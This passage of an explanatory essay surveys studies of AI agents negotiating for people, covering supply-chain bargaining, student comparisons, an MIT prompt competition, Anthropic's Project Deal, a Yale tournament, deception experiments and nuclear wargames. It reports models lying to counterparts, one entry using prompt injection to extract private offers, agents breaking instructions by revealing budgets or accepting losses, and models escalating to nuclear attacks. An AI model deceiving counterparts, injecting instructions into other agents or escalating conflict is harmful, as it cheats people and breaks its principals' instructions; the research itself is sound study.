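| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
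| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Perfectly rational bargainers | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The best evidence for this view comes from the loss-making contracts. Flagship models never signed one, while the baseline models did so in almost a fifth of negotiations, although they were instructed to refuse such terms. Most of these contracts came from the two models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 per cent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model with a reasoning mode, had a rate of 2.9 per cent. The two models without a reasoning mode are also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. When flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, they agreed in all 1,440 negotiations, and only three contracts lost money for one side.

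The first surplus column ignores when a deal closes, while the second also counts the value lost to delay. The agents realised 95.4 per cent of the surplus by the first measure and lost 33.8 per cent of it by the second. The prompts gave the parties four combinations of discount factors, using 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. By round three, a deal keeps 81 per cent of its value for a party with a factor of 0.9, but only 16 per cent for a party with a factor of 0.4. Of the 33.8 per cent lost, about 4.6 points come from poor terms, failed deals and loss-making contracts, and the other 29.2 come from delay.

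Rational bargainers would wait less because they would use their first offer to find out what the other side knows. A rational seller that moves first proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller knows that demand is low, and they settle in the next round. The agents instead opened with an order of about 60 units, halfway between 40 and 80, and then haggled.

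Flagship models haggled for the most rounds, and they did no better than the baseline models once delay was counted. Qwen3-Max, a flagship, and Gemini 2.5 Flash both realised 98.7 per cent of the surplus before delay was counted. After it was counted, Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds, kept 50.8 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took 2.45, kept 79.3 per cent. The penalty for delay is only a stress test when rounds take seconds, but the loss could be real if a manager has to approve each offer.

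### Agents and business students

PieArena adds a comparison with people. Zhu and colleagues recorded 167 sessions with business students at the end of a negotiation course, and collected more than 25,000 transcripts of negotiations between agents. In one scenario, a job offer with several issues, 23 pairs of students realised 87.4 per cent of the possible surplus on average. Thirteen models then played the same scenario against copies of themselves. They did so first on their own, and then with a scaffold that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. Here are some of the results:

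| Negotiators | Surplus without the scaffold | Surplus with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Student pairs | 87.4% | |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students. But Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models at the time, did significantly worse, so general capability doesn't reliably predict this skill. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students, and the models that had done poorly without it improved most. A company with a weaker model may therefore get much of the benefit of a stronger one by using better prompts.

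The other sessions set students against GPT-5. In 89 of them, the student sold a property to GPT-5, and price was the only issue. GPT-5 took about 60 per cent of the surplus on average, though some of that lead may come from always playing the buyer. The remaining 55 sessions were hiring negotiations with seven issues, and the researchers assigned roles at random. The students had also just had lessons on trading concessions across issues. They took about 54 per cent of the surplus, a lead small enough to be chance. The hiring result fits the optimistic view better because both sides made substantial gains, whereas in the property sale whatever GPT-5 gained the student lost.

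The researchers also found that some of the best negotiators lied often. Based on the transcripts, the lie rate was about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 11 per cent for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their counterparts tended to take slightly more of the surplus.

Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying rose from 23 per cent in negotiations over several issues to 50 per cent in those over price alone, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6 to 47 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments about price rest on claims nobody can check, such as a quote from a rival. The pattern gives some support to the optimistic view, since these agents lied less when they had more to gain together.

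The models' arithmetic improved sharply between generations. GPT-4.1 calculated correctly in 5.4 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in almost all and GPT-5.2 in all. Grok 3 was correct in only 15.3 per cent of cases and still did about as well as the students on the job offer. A model can evidently find good trades while getting its sums wrong, but its principal could not rely on what it said a deal was worth.

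Most models followed the instruction not to accept less than their alternative. The worst, ERNIE-4.5, complied 95 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final form in only 68 per cent of cases, often because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. Such errors would be a nuisance for a company's software, but they are weak evidence about the model's judgement.

### Trading chips without conversation

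Language models might do well in these tests because they are good at talking. The game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Qian, Zhu and colleagues, has no free conversation. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, and each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the others accept or refuse. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, trading it to the second player for a green chip creates 70 cents of surplus, which the two players share.

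The researchers had 216 people play for money, then replayed the games from the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program. They call the program a Bayesian agent because it assigns a probability to every set of values the other players might have. When a player accepts or refuses a trade, the program drops the sets that the response rules out. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

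The Bayesian agents realised 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible surplus, depending on the number of chip colours. People and GPT-4o realised 54 to 69 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45 per cent. People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about one chip for one. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same model mostly accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused.

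So the largest total came from agents that each tried only to help themselves. The language models' generosity produced no more surplus than people's rougher sense of fairness. Generosity also had a drawback, because a player that trades early may lack the chips for a better offer. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving up nine of its ten red chips, and then could not take an offer worth $2.00 that required all ten. Qian and colleagues warn that tougher counterparts could exploit agents that concede so readily. Their experiment could not test this, because every group contained only one kind of player.

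### When people choose how much to delegate

An agent benefits its principal only if the principal uses it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave people an agent for the same chip game and let them decide how much to rely on it. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompts written for the game. When copies of the agent played one another, they realised 59.5 per cent of the possible surplus, compared with 53.7 per cent for groups of people.

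In the experiment, 243 people in groups of three played three games, each with a different kind of help. An adviser suggested a move that the player could edit or ignore. A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players decided every turn whether to use the help.

When asked which they would choose in future, 44 per cent of participants chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted none of them. Yet groups with the delegate did best, with a surplus 8.4 percentage points higher than that of groups without AI. The gains were 2.6 points for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's gain is statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers correct for making three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from the earlier study, so differences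 between participants may have contributed to the gains.

All three kinds of help used the same model, so Zhu, Thain and colleagues looked at what people did with its suggestions. In adviser games, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created about 20 per cent more surplus than those players devised alone. But players asked the adviser for a proposal only 55 per cent of the time, and they edited 29 per cent of the proposals they got, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. Only 30.5 per cent changed an offer after hearing from the coach. Time pressure may explain some of this, because the model took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, and players then had to read the answer and act on it.

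One result bears directly on the optimists' claim that the other party also benefits. In delegate games, people who made all their own offers gained about 22 per cent more than players in groups without AI, and slightly more than those who delegated. If the delegates caused this, they increased the surplus for everyone. But the gain was not significant after correction, and people chose whether to delegate, so those who made their own offers may have gained more because they were skilled bargainers. Adviser games had almost as many accepted AI proposals, of similar quality, yet people who made their own offers in those games showed no such gain. The researchers conclude that self-selection explains at least part of the result.

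### Warm agents and ruthless ones

The largest body of evidence comes from varying the agents' instructions instead of their models. In the 2025 MIT competition mentioned earlier, which included more than 180,000 negotiations, 253 entrants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Another model scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy), and the researchers compared warmth and dominance (assertiveness) with the results.

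Warm agents reached more deals than cold ones. In the rental and job scenarios, where trading concessions could increase the total value available, they also earned more points for themselves and created more joint value. They did better because fewer of their negotiations broke down. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they closed but reached an impasse more often.

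MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, and then to use everything it had learned to get as much as it could. It did well for itself, and its counterparts came away satisfied.

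The competition supports the idea that an agent can serve its principal by being pleasant to deal with. It does not show that more capable models reach deals that are better for both sides, since all the agents used the same small, older model. The entrants also chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other respects. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

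Some tactics worked only because both parties were machines. One was prompt injection, writing a message that a model mistakes for an instruction it should follow. An entry that used it got counterparts to reveal offers they would otherwise have kept private. The entry was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for its counterparts' satisfaction.

Another successful tactic was ordinary preparation, which the agent did more consistently than people usually do. Before making offers, it worked through its goals, its limit, the importance of each issue and the other side's likely priorities, and it hid this reasoning from its counterpart. It earned the most points in the rental and job scenarios, and its counterparts were more satisfied than those of all but one other agent. Careful preparation therefore helped both sides, as the optimists would expect. Prompt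 injection is evidence against their view, because it let one side profit from a weakness in the other.

### From a larger surplus to a gain for each side

The argument for mutual benefit depends on each party being able to refuse a deal. If both agents know what a deal is worth to their principals and never accept one worth less than the alternative, then by definition every deal leaves both sides better off. The flagship models in the supply-chain experiments met both conditions almost perfectly. But these conditions guarantee only that each side gains something. One side can still get less from a deal with a larger total surplus than from a deal with a smaller one, as in the earlier example of fast delivery.

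Models that reach equally efficient deals can split the gains very differently. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both realised 98.7 per cent of the surplus before delay, but the seller got 56 per cent of the gains when Gemini bargained with itself and 9 per cent when Qwen did. A gap in ability between buyer and seller cannot explain these splits, because each model faced a copy of itself. Contests between strong and weak agents raise a separate problem.

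Across the main supply-chain experiments, the patience that the researchers assigned to each side accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the surplus was split, and capability for only 8 per cent. A weak position had less effect on the models than it should in theory. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13 per cent of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40 per cent.

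A better model can even leave the other side slightly worse off while closing far more deals. In the price-only sales that Zhang and colleagues ran against a fixed program, Claude Opus 4.6 took 3.7 times as much surplus as GPT-4o-mini. It closed about 1.9 times as many of the possible deals, which helps both sides, and took about 1.9 times as large a share of each, which comes out of the counterpart's gain. Subtracting the agent's surplus from the deal rate gives what the program got:

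| Agent | Deal rate | Agent's surplus | Program's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 29.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% |

The program did best against Doubao, which closed nearly every deal but bargained less hard than the other models. Better models made a larger total gain possible here, but whether the counterpart shared in that gain depended on how hard the model bargained.

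A high agreement rate is also weak evidence that agents have found the trades that would help both sides. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had two families of models negotiate job offers and supplier contracts with five issues, including one that both sides wanted to settle the same way. The agents agreed in 96.2 per cent of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7 per cent of their deals were on the Pareto frontier. In 76.6 per cent of deals, they missed the best option on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. On average, they left 20.5 per cent of the available joint value unclaimed, only slightly better than the 24.1 per cent left by a deal picked at random from those both sides would accept.

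These results probably differ from the supply-chain results because the agents had different information. Liang and Xu gave both sides the formulas for each other's profits and kept only the level of demand private. Li and colleagues kept each side's priorities on all five issues private, so the agents had to discover where they could trade. Telling agents those priorities may not be enough, since *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that informed agents did not reliably get better results.

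Being able to refuse a deal protects a principal only if the agent can recognise a bad one, which is harder when the deal's value depends on chance. In the supply-chain experiments, a seller only had to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer had to estimate revenue from uncertain demand. Buyers signed loss-making contracts in 5.1 per cent of negotiations and sellers in 1.4 per cent.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found a larger effect in contracts between a customer and a supplier. Without randomness, the models' contracts were fairly efficient, and some were on the Pareto frontier. In a highly random environment, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides. Each result averages only three contracts, so the count could easily change. But a simple program that made concessions step by step found mutually beneficial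 contracts in highly random environments, even with private information, so the models missed available gains.

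## The view that stronger agents take from weaker ones

A deal can benefit both sides even if one of them would have done better against a weaker negotiator. Suppose that in the earlier sale, with a surplus of 30, two weak agents reach a deal 80 per cent of the time and split the gains evenly. Each side gains 12 on average. The seller then switches to a stronger agent, which always closes the deal and takes two thirds of the surplus. The average total gain rises from 24 to 30, with the seller's gain rising to 20 and the buyer's falling to 10.

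Pessimists expect stronger agents to take from weaker ones often. The skills that help an agent find a larger surplus also help it claim more of it, which leaves less for the other side. People and firms with more money can buy better agents. If those with weaker agents can't tell that they are losing, they have no reason to switch agents.

### Larger totals and less even shares

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen, Henderson and Hammond (2026) found that a more capable agent both enlarges the total gain and takes an unfair share of it. They ran 5,000 games across more than 30 models, with up to ten agents in a game. They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

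In three games, the agents divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty, and decided which shared projects to fund and who would pay. To judge whether an agent took too much, the researchers compared its result with a fair baseline. Zhang's Princeton thesis of the same title gives the baselines as the Nash bargaining solution for the items and the treaty, and Lindahl cost sharing for the shared projects. Under Lindahl's rule, people pay for a shared project in proportion to what it is worth to them. If a park costs 100 and is worth 90 to one person and 60 to another, the first pays 60 and the second pays 40.

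As capability rose, the agents together realised more of the possible surplus, but the stronger ones also took more from the weaker ones, so choosing a more capable agent did not guarantee a Pareto improvement. Play turned from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models, which means the gaps between models already on sale are large enough for this to happen.

More capable models did not always do better when the agents' interests conflicted strongly, and giving a model more room to reason before it answered did not reliably help. Gaps in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, but the thesis also reports that exploitation was strongest in item division and treaties, so this result seems less settled than the rest. When money was short in the budget game, the agents mainly struggled to coordinate at all. Preliminary games with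 more than two agents suggest that a stronger agent can keep its advantage in a group and sometimes increase it, partly through coalitions.

### How the best bargainer got its prices

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament at Yale that shows what a strong agent does differently. Five models from 2025 each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. All 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal was possible for 400 of the listings.

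OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus both as a seller and as a buyer. The table shows how each model did as a seller, averaged over the same five buyers. The last column shows the buyers' share, which is the deal rate minus the seller's surplus.

| Seller | Deal rate | Seller's surplus | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95.6% | 73.6% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 66.6% | 25.1% |
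| GPT-4.1 | 95.2% | 54.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.9% | 54.7% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 92% | 45.7% | about 46% |

Buyers who faced o3 closed slightly more deals than those who faced DeepSeek-V3, but gained less than half as much. Almost all of o3's advantage as a seller came from taking a larger share of the surplus.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then came down faster than any of them. The high opening gave it room to find out how much each buyer would pay, and coming down quickly meant that it still closed the deal. Each buyer paid a different price depending on how much it resisted, which economists call price discrimination. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, o3 took 88.4 per cent of the surplus in the deals they made. In a sale where the seller needs at least 40 and the buyer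 would pay up to 70, that means a price of about 66.50.

Flash did badly as a buyer because it conceded so quickly. Each round it gave up on average 67 per cent of the gap between its last offer and its limit, compared with 47 per cent for o3. A buyer that opens at 40 with a limit of 70 would next offer about 60 and then 67 at Flash's rate, but about 54 and then 62 at o3's. Conceding quickly did not help Flash reach agreement, since it had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, at 86.4 per cent.

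The most worrying result comes from the 200 listings for which no worthwhile deal existed. The agents' prompts included an explicit rule against accepting a loss. Yet when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 23 of the 200 listings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 19. No other buyer had a comparable effect. By the distinction drawn earlier, these sales are closer to active harm than to a poor bargain, though the seller's agent could have refused each one.

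General capability may not explain the ranking. All five models received the same written advice, which included opening aggressively, and o3 may have done better partly because it followed that advice better. The order of the weaker models also changed with their role. DeepSeek-V3, for example, ranked third as a buyer and last as a seller. Liang and Xu found in their supply-chain experiments that a model's developer could affect the division of the surplus more than the model's capability did. The strongest negotiator may not even be a language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which nine language models faced two purpose-built negotiation programs. The language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. "Stronger" in this argument therefore has to mean stronger at bargaining, which general capability rankings don't measure.

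### A market with real belongings

Simulated sales don't show whether the differences would matter with real goods and ordinary instructions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best evidence on this so far. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each chatted with Claude for under ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in the office messaging system for a week without consulting anyone.

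Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference, and they learned which market was real only after a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

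Because the same items were for sale in every market, the researchers could compare what an item fetched with different agents. These are their main estimates:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
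| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. The two price effects add up, so an item would cost about $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. That is a substantial difference, since the average price was about $20 and the median was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several agents bid for it, while Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained.

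The price effects are transfers between buyers and sellers. The two extra deals per person might be new gains from trade, which would support the optimists' view. But Opus and Haiku agents were competing in the same market, so some of them may be deals that Haiku users missed.

Participants barely noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. These averages could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, so a better test is how people ranked the whole set of items they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. With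 only 28 people, the test would have missed a moderate preference for Opus, so it doesn't show that they were indifferent.

People understandably failed to notice. Someone who sold a bike for $38 saw a completed sale at a plausible price and couldn't have known that another agent would have got $65 from the same buyer.

Telling an agent to be aggressive did not make up for a weaker model. Items from sellers who asked for hard bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers accounted for that, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that chance could also easily explain. Prompts made a large difference in the MIT competition, but its entrants wrote whole prompts designed to win, while the employees made a remark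 or two in an interview that Claude then turned into instructions.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had a similar result. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to find them another. The company then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again made more difference than the instructions. But the agents' main problem was that they knew too little about what people wanted to read. After a five-minute chat, an agent could pick which of two books its principal preferred 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

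Project Deal's sample limits how far its results generalise. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice for that reason. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Both models came from Anthropic, so differences between companies remain untested. The completed deals were also not a random sample of possible deals, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities. Nobody lost money through having Haiku, because the real market had no Haiku agents. Weak agents would probably do worse in a market of firms trying to profit from each other, but this experiment doesn't show how much worse.

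### Agents that overspend

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, had agents negotiate sales of cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below wholesale. At the lowest budget, the buyer should have walked away.

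The researchers picked DeepSeek-R1 as a strong agent and three weaker models to set against it. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |
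| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |

A weak agent cost sellers much more than buyers, and the figures understate the sellers' loss. The 14 per cent is a fall in payments, though Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit. The seller's costs stay the same when the price falls, so if something costs 80 to supply and the price drops from 100 to 86, revenue falls by 14 per cent and profit by 70 per cent. The average payment was about $1.4 million because the products included property, so a few expensive houses probably largely determine these percentages.

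Closing more deals did not indicate greater skill. GPT-3.5 completed more sales than average, but GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit. When six sizes of the same Qwen model negotiated against one another, the larger ones generally got better prices in both roles. This is better evidence about capability than a comparison between different companies' models, because the Qwen models differ mainly in size.

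Some agents lost money mostly through their own mistakes. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer had set a limit of $500 for an iPhone with a list price of about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and then agreed to pay $900. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget at a rate of 11.8 per cent and GPT-3.5 at 6.3 per cent. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 0.4 per cent, despite being a weak negotiator in other tests, so keeping to a limit is evidently a separate ability from getting a good price.

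Many buyers' agents also revealed their budget as soon as the seller asked, although they had been instructed not to unless they had to. The seller then raised the price to that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyer accepted. Even when they did not reveal the budget, agents with generous budgets tended to take the first price within it. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest.

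Most of these models are several generations old, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts. The leading models of spring 2026 almost never accepted a loss against the fixed program in TERMS-Bench. The overspending results are therefore poor evidence of how the best current agents behave. They may still indicate how small models that run on a phone behave, and the researchers worry most about shoppers who use those models to bargain with a large merchant's system.

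### Who lies, and who believes it

If strong agents win by deceiving weak ones, an agent with private knowledge should do well against one without it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this in *Used Car Salesbots?* with cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Sometimes both knew each other's price limits, and sometimes only one did, while the other knew just a range containing the limit.

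Five models played against copies of themselves, with 80 sales in each condition. GPT-5.2 scored the transcripts from 0 to 4 for the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity. An honesty score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means statements that are misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, which is slightly trusting. In one sale, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

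So the agents that knew more misled the ones that knew less, and the ones that knew less tended to believe them. Yet the uninformed side got the better price with every model:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Theory predicts the reverse. The opening offers seem to explain the result. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit for a bag of rice is between $1.20 and $2.10 might open at $1.30, when the seller's true limit is $1.80. The buyer can't tell that this offer is unreasonable, so it starts from a tough position and moves up. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of sales, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both sides knew everything. Informed agents opened more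 gently and conceded more, as though knowing that a deal was possible made them more willing to settle. The researchers compare this with the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

They also ran GPT-5.2 without messages, so the agents saw only prices. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed. Prices mattered more than messages, which fits the Yale tournament, where the best seller stood out for its opening price.

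The study can't show whether a strong model deceives a weak one more successfully, because every model negotiated with a copy of itself. The honesty scores also depend on the judge. A second judge model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but classed more statements as outright lies. The only human check was by one of the researchers, who read 20 sales. The models' failure to profit from private knowledge may not be permanent. When the researchers trained a small model to maximise its own gains, it got better prices and became less honest.

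### Better than no deal, but compared with what?

In most of these deals, the weaker party was still better off than if it had not traded. In the Yale tournament, when a worthwhile deal was possible, every model broke its own limit less than 1 per cent of the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 11.6 per cent of the surplus when it bought from o3, or about 3.50 out of 30 in the sale where the seller would accept 40 and the buyer would pay 70. The exceptions are the sales that GPT-4.1 and Flash made at a loss when they should have refused to trade.

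But the better comparison is usually with the other deals a person could have made, not with having no deal. The folding bike sold for $38, but the same buyer would have paid $65 if the owner had had a better agent. Likewise, a shopper whose agent gets them a tenth of the surplus might have got half by haggling in person or buying from somebody else.

In the Yale tournament, the stronger buyer, o3, closed more deals than Flash, but sellers still earned less from it because it took a larger share of the surplus. Sellers reached a deal with Flash 86.4 per cent of the time and with o3 98.0 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates by the share sellers kept in those deals gives them about 65 per cent of the possible surplus from Flash and 52 per cent from o3.

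Deals could still be uneven if everyone had the same strong agent. The buyer got 48.5 per cent of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, but only 32.3 per cent when o3 did. The seller always named the first price in this tournament, and o3 seems to gain more from that advantage. If every buyer and seller upgraded from DeepSeek-V3 to o3, buyers as a group could end up worse off.

The reply also assumes that someone who keeps getting poor terms will eventually go elsewhere. The evidence from Project Deal against the reply is strongest here, because people who can't see what another agent would have got them have little reason to change. Liang and Xu advise firms to simulate the exact pairing of models before they delegate a negotiation, because a model's results against itself don't carry over to other opponents. A company with thousands of supplier contracts can afford to do that,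 but somebody selling a bicycle probably won't, and may not know which model the buyer is using.

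## The view that models slide into conflict

Some researchers expect language model agents to escalate (take more harmful or more forceful action) when they should concede, in disputes that neither side can simply leave. Many disputes are of this kind. For example, two agents may want the same territory or control of the same computer, and each can damage the other while they argue. In a sale, by contrast, a buyer who dislikes the terms can walk away and lose nothing.

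According to this view, backing down looks to an agent like failing to carry out its instructions. The agent usually can't check why a counterpart is in its way, so it may treat an accident or a conflicting order as hostility. If the counterpart reasons the same way, each response gives the other side a reason to escalate. Intelligence alone may not help, because a model can describe this spiral accurately and still continue it. Over dozens of turns, an agent also has many chances to do something irreversible.

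If this view is right, the harm could be worse than exploitation. A weak buyer facing o3 still gained a little from most deals, but two agents that keep escalating can both end up worse off than if they had never interacted.

### The first wargame

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first finding of this kind. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), it was the first paper to use research on international relations to measure how language models escalate.

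Eight copies of one model each ran a fictional nation for 14 turns, and each turn represented a day. The researchers loosely based the nations on real ones and gave some the goal of changing the world order. On each turn, an agent could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began just after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others in peace.

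The researchers scored every action by its severity:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation that takes one de-escalatory step, one act of posturing and one of non-violent escalation scores −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. One nuclear attack counts as much as five acts of non-violent escalation.

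None of the five models de-escalated significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-3.5 escalated most, and its average score in the peaceful scenario rose from about 10 to 26. In some simulations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. Every model also built up its military, although it could have chosen to disarm.

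GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the peaceful scenario, or 1.2 times per simulation. The rate was about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. That version once explained an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

The evidence for a steady slide into conflict is weaker than the evidence for sudden outbursts. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model and scenario, but with only ten simulations of each, most of those differences could be due to chance. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They say that people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames, but no people played this one for comparison. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5, so a reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected the problem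 to fade as models improved.

### A nuclear crisis between two models

Two years later, Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, tried a more demanding game with much newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

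On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its rival's next action. It then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice before making its own.

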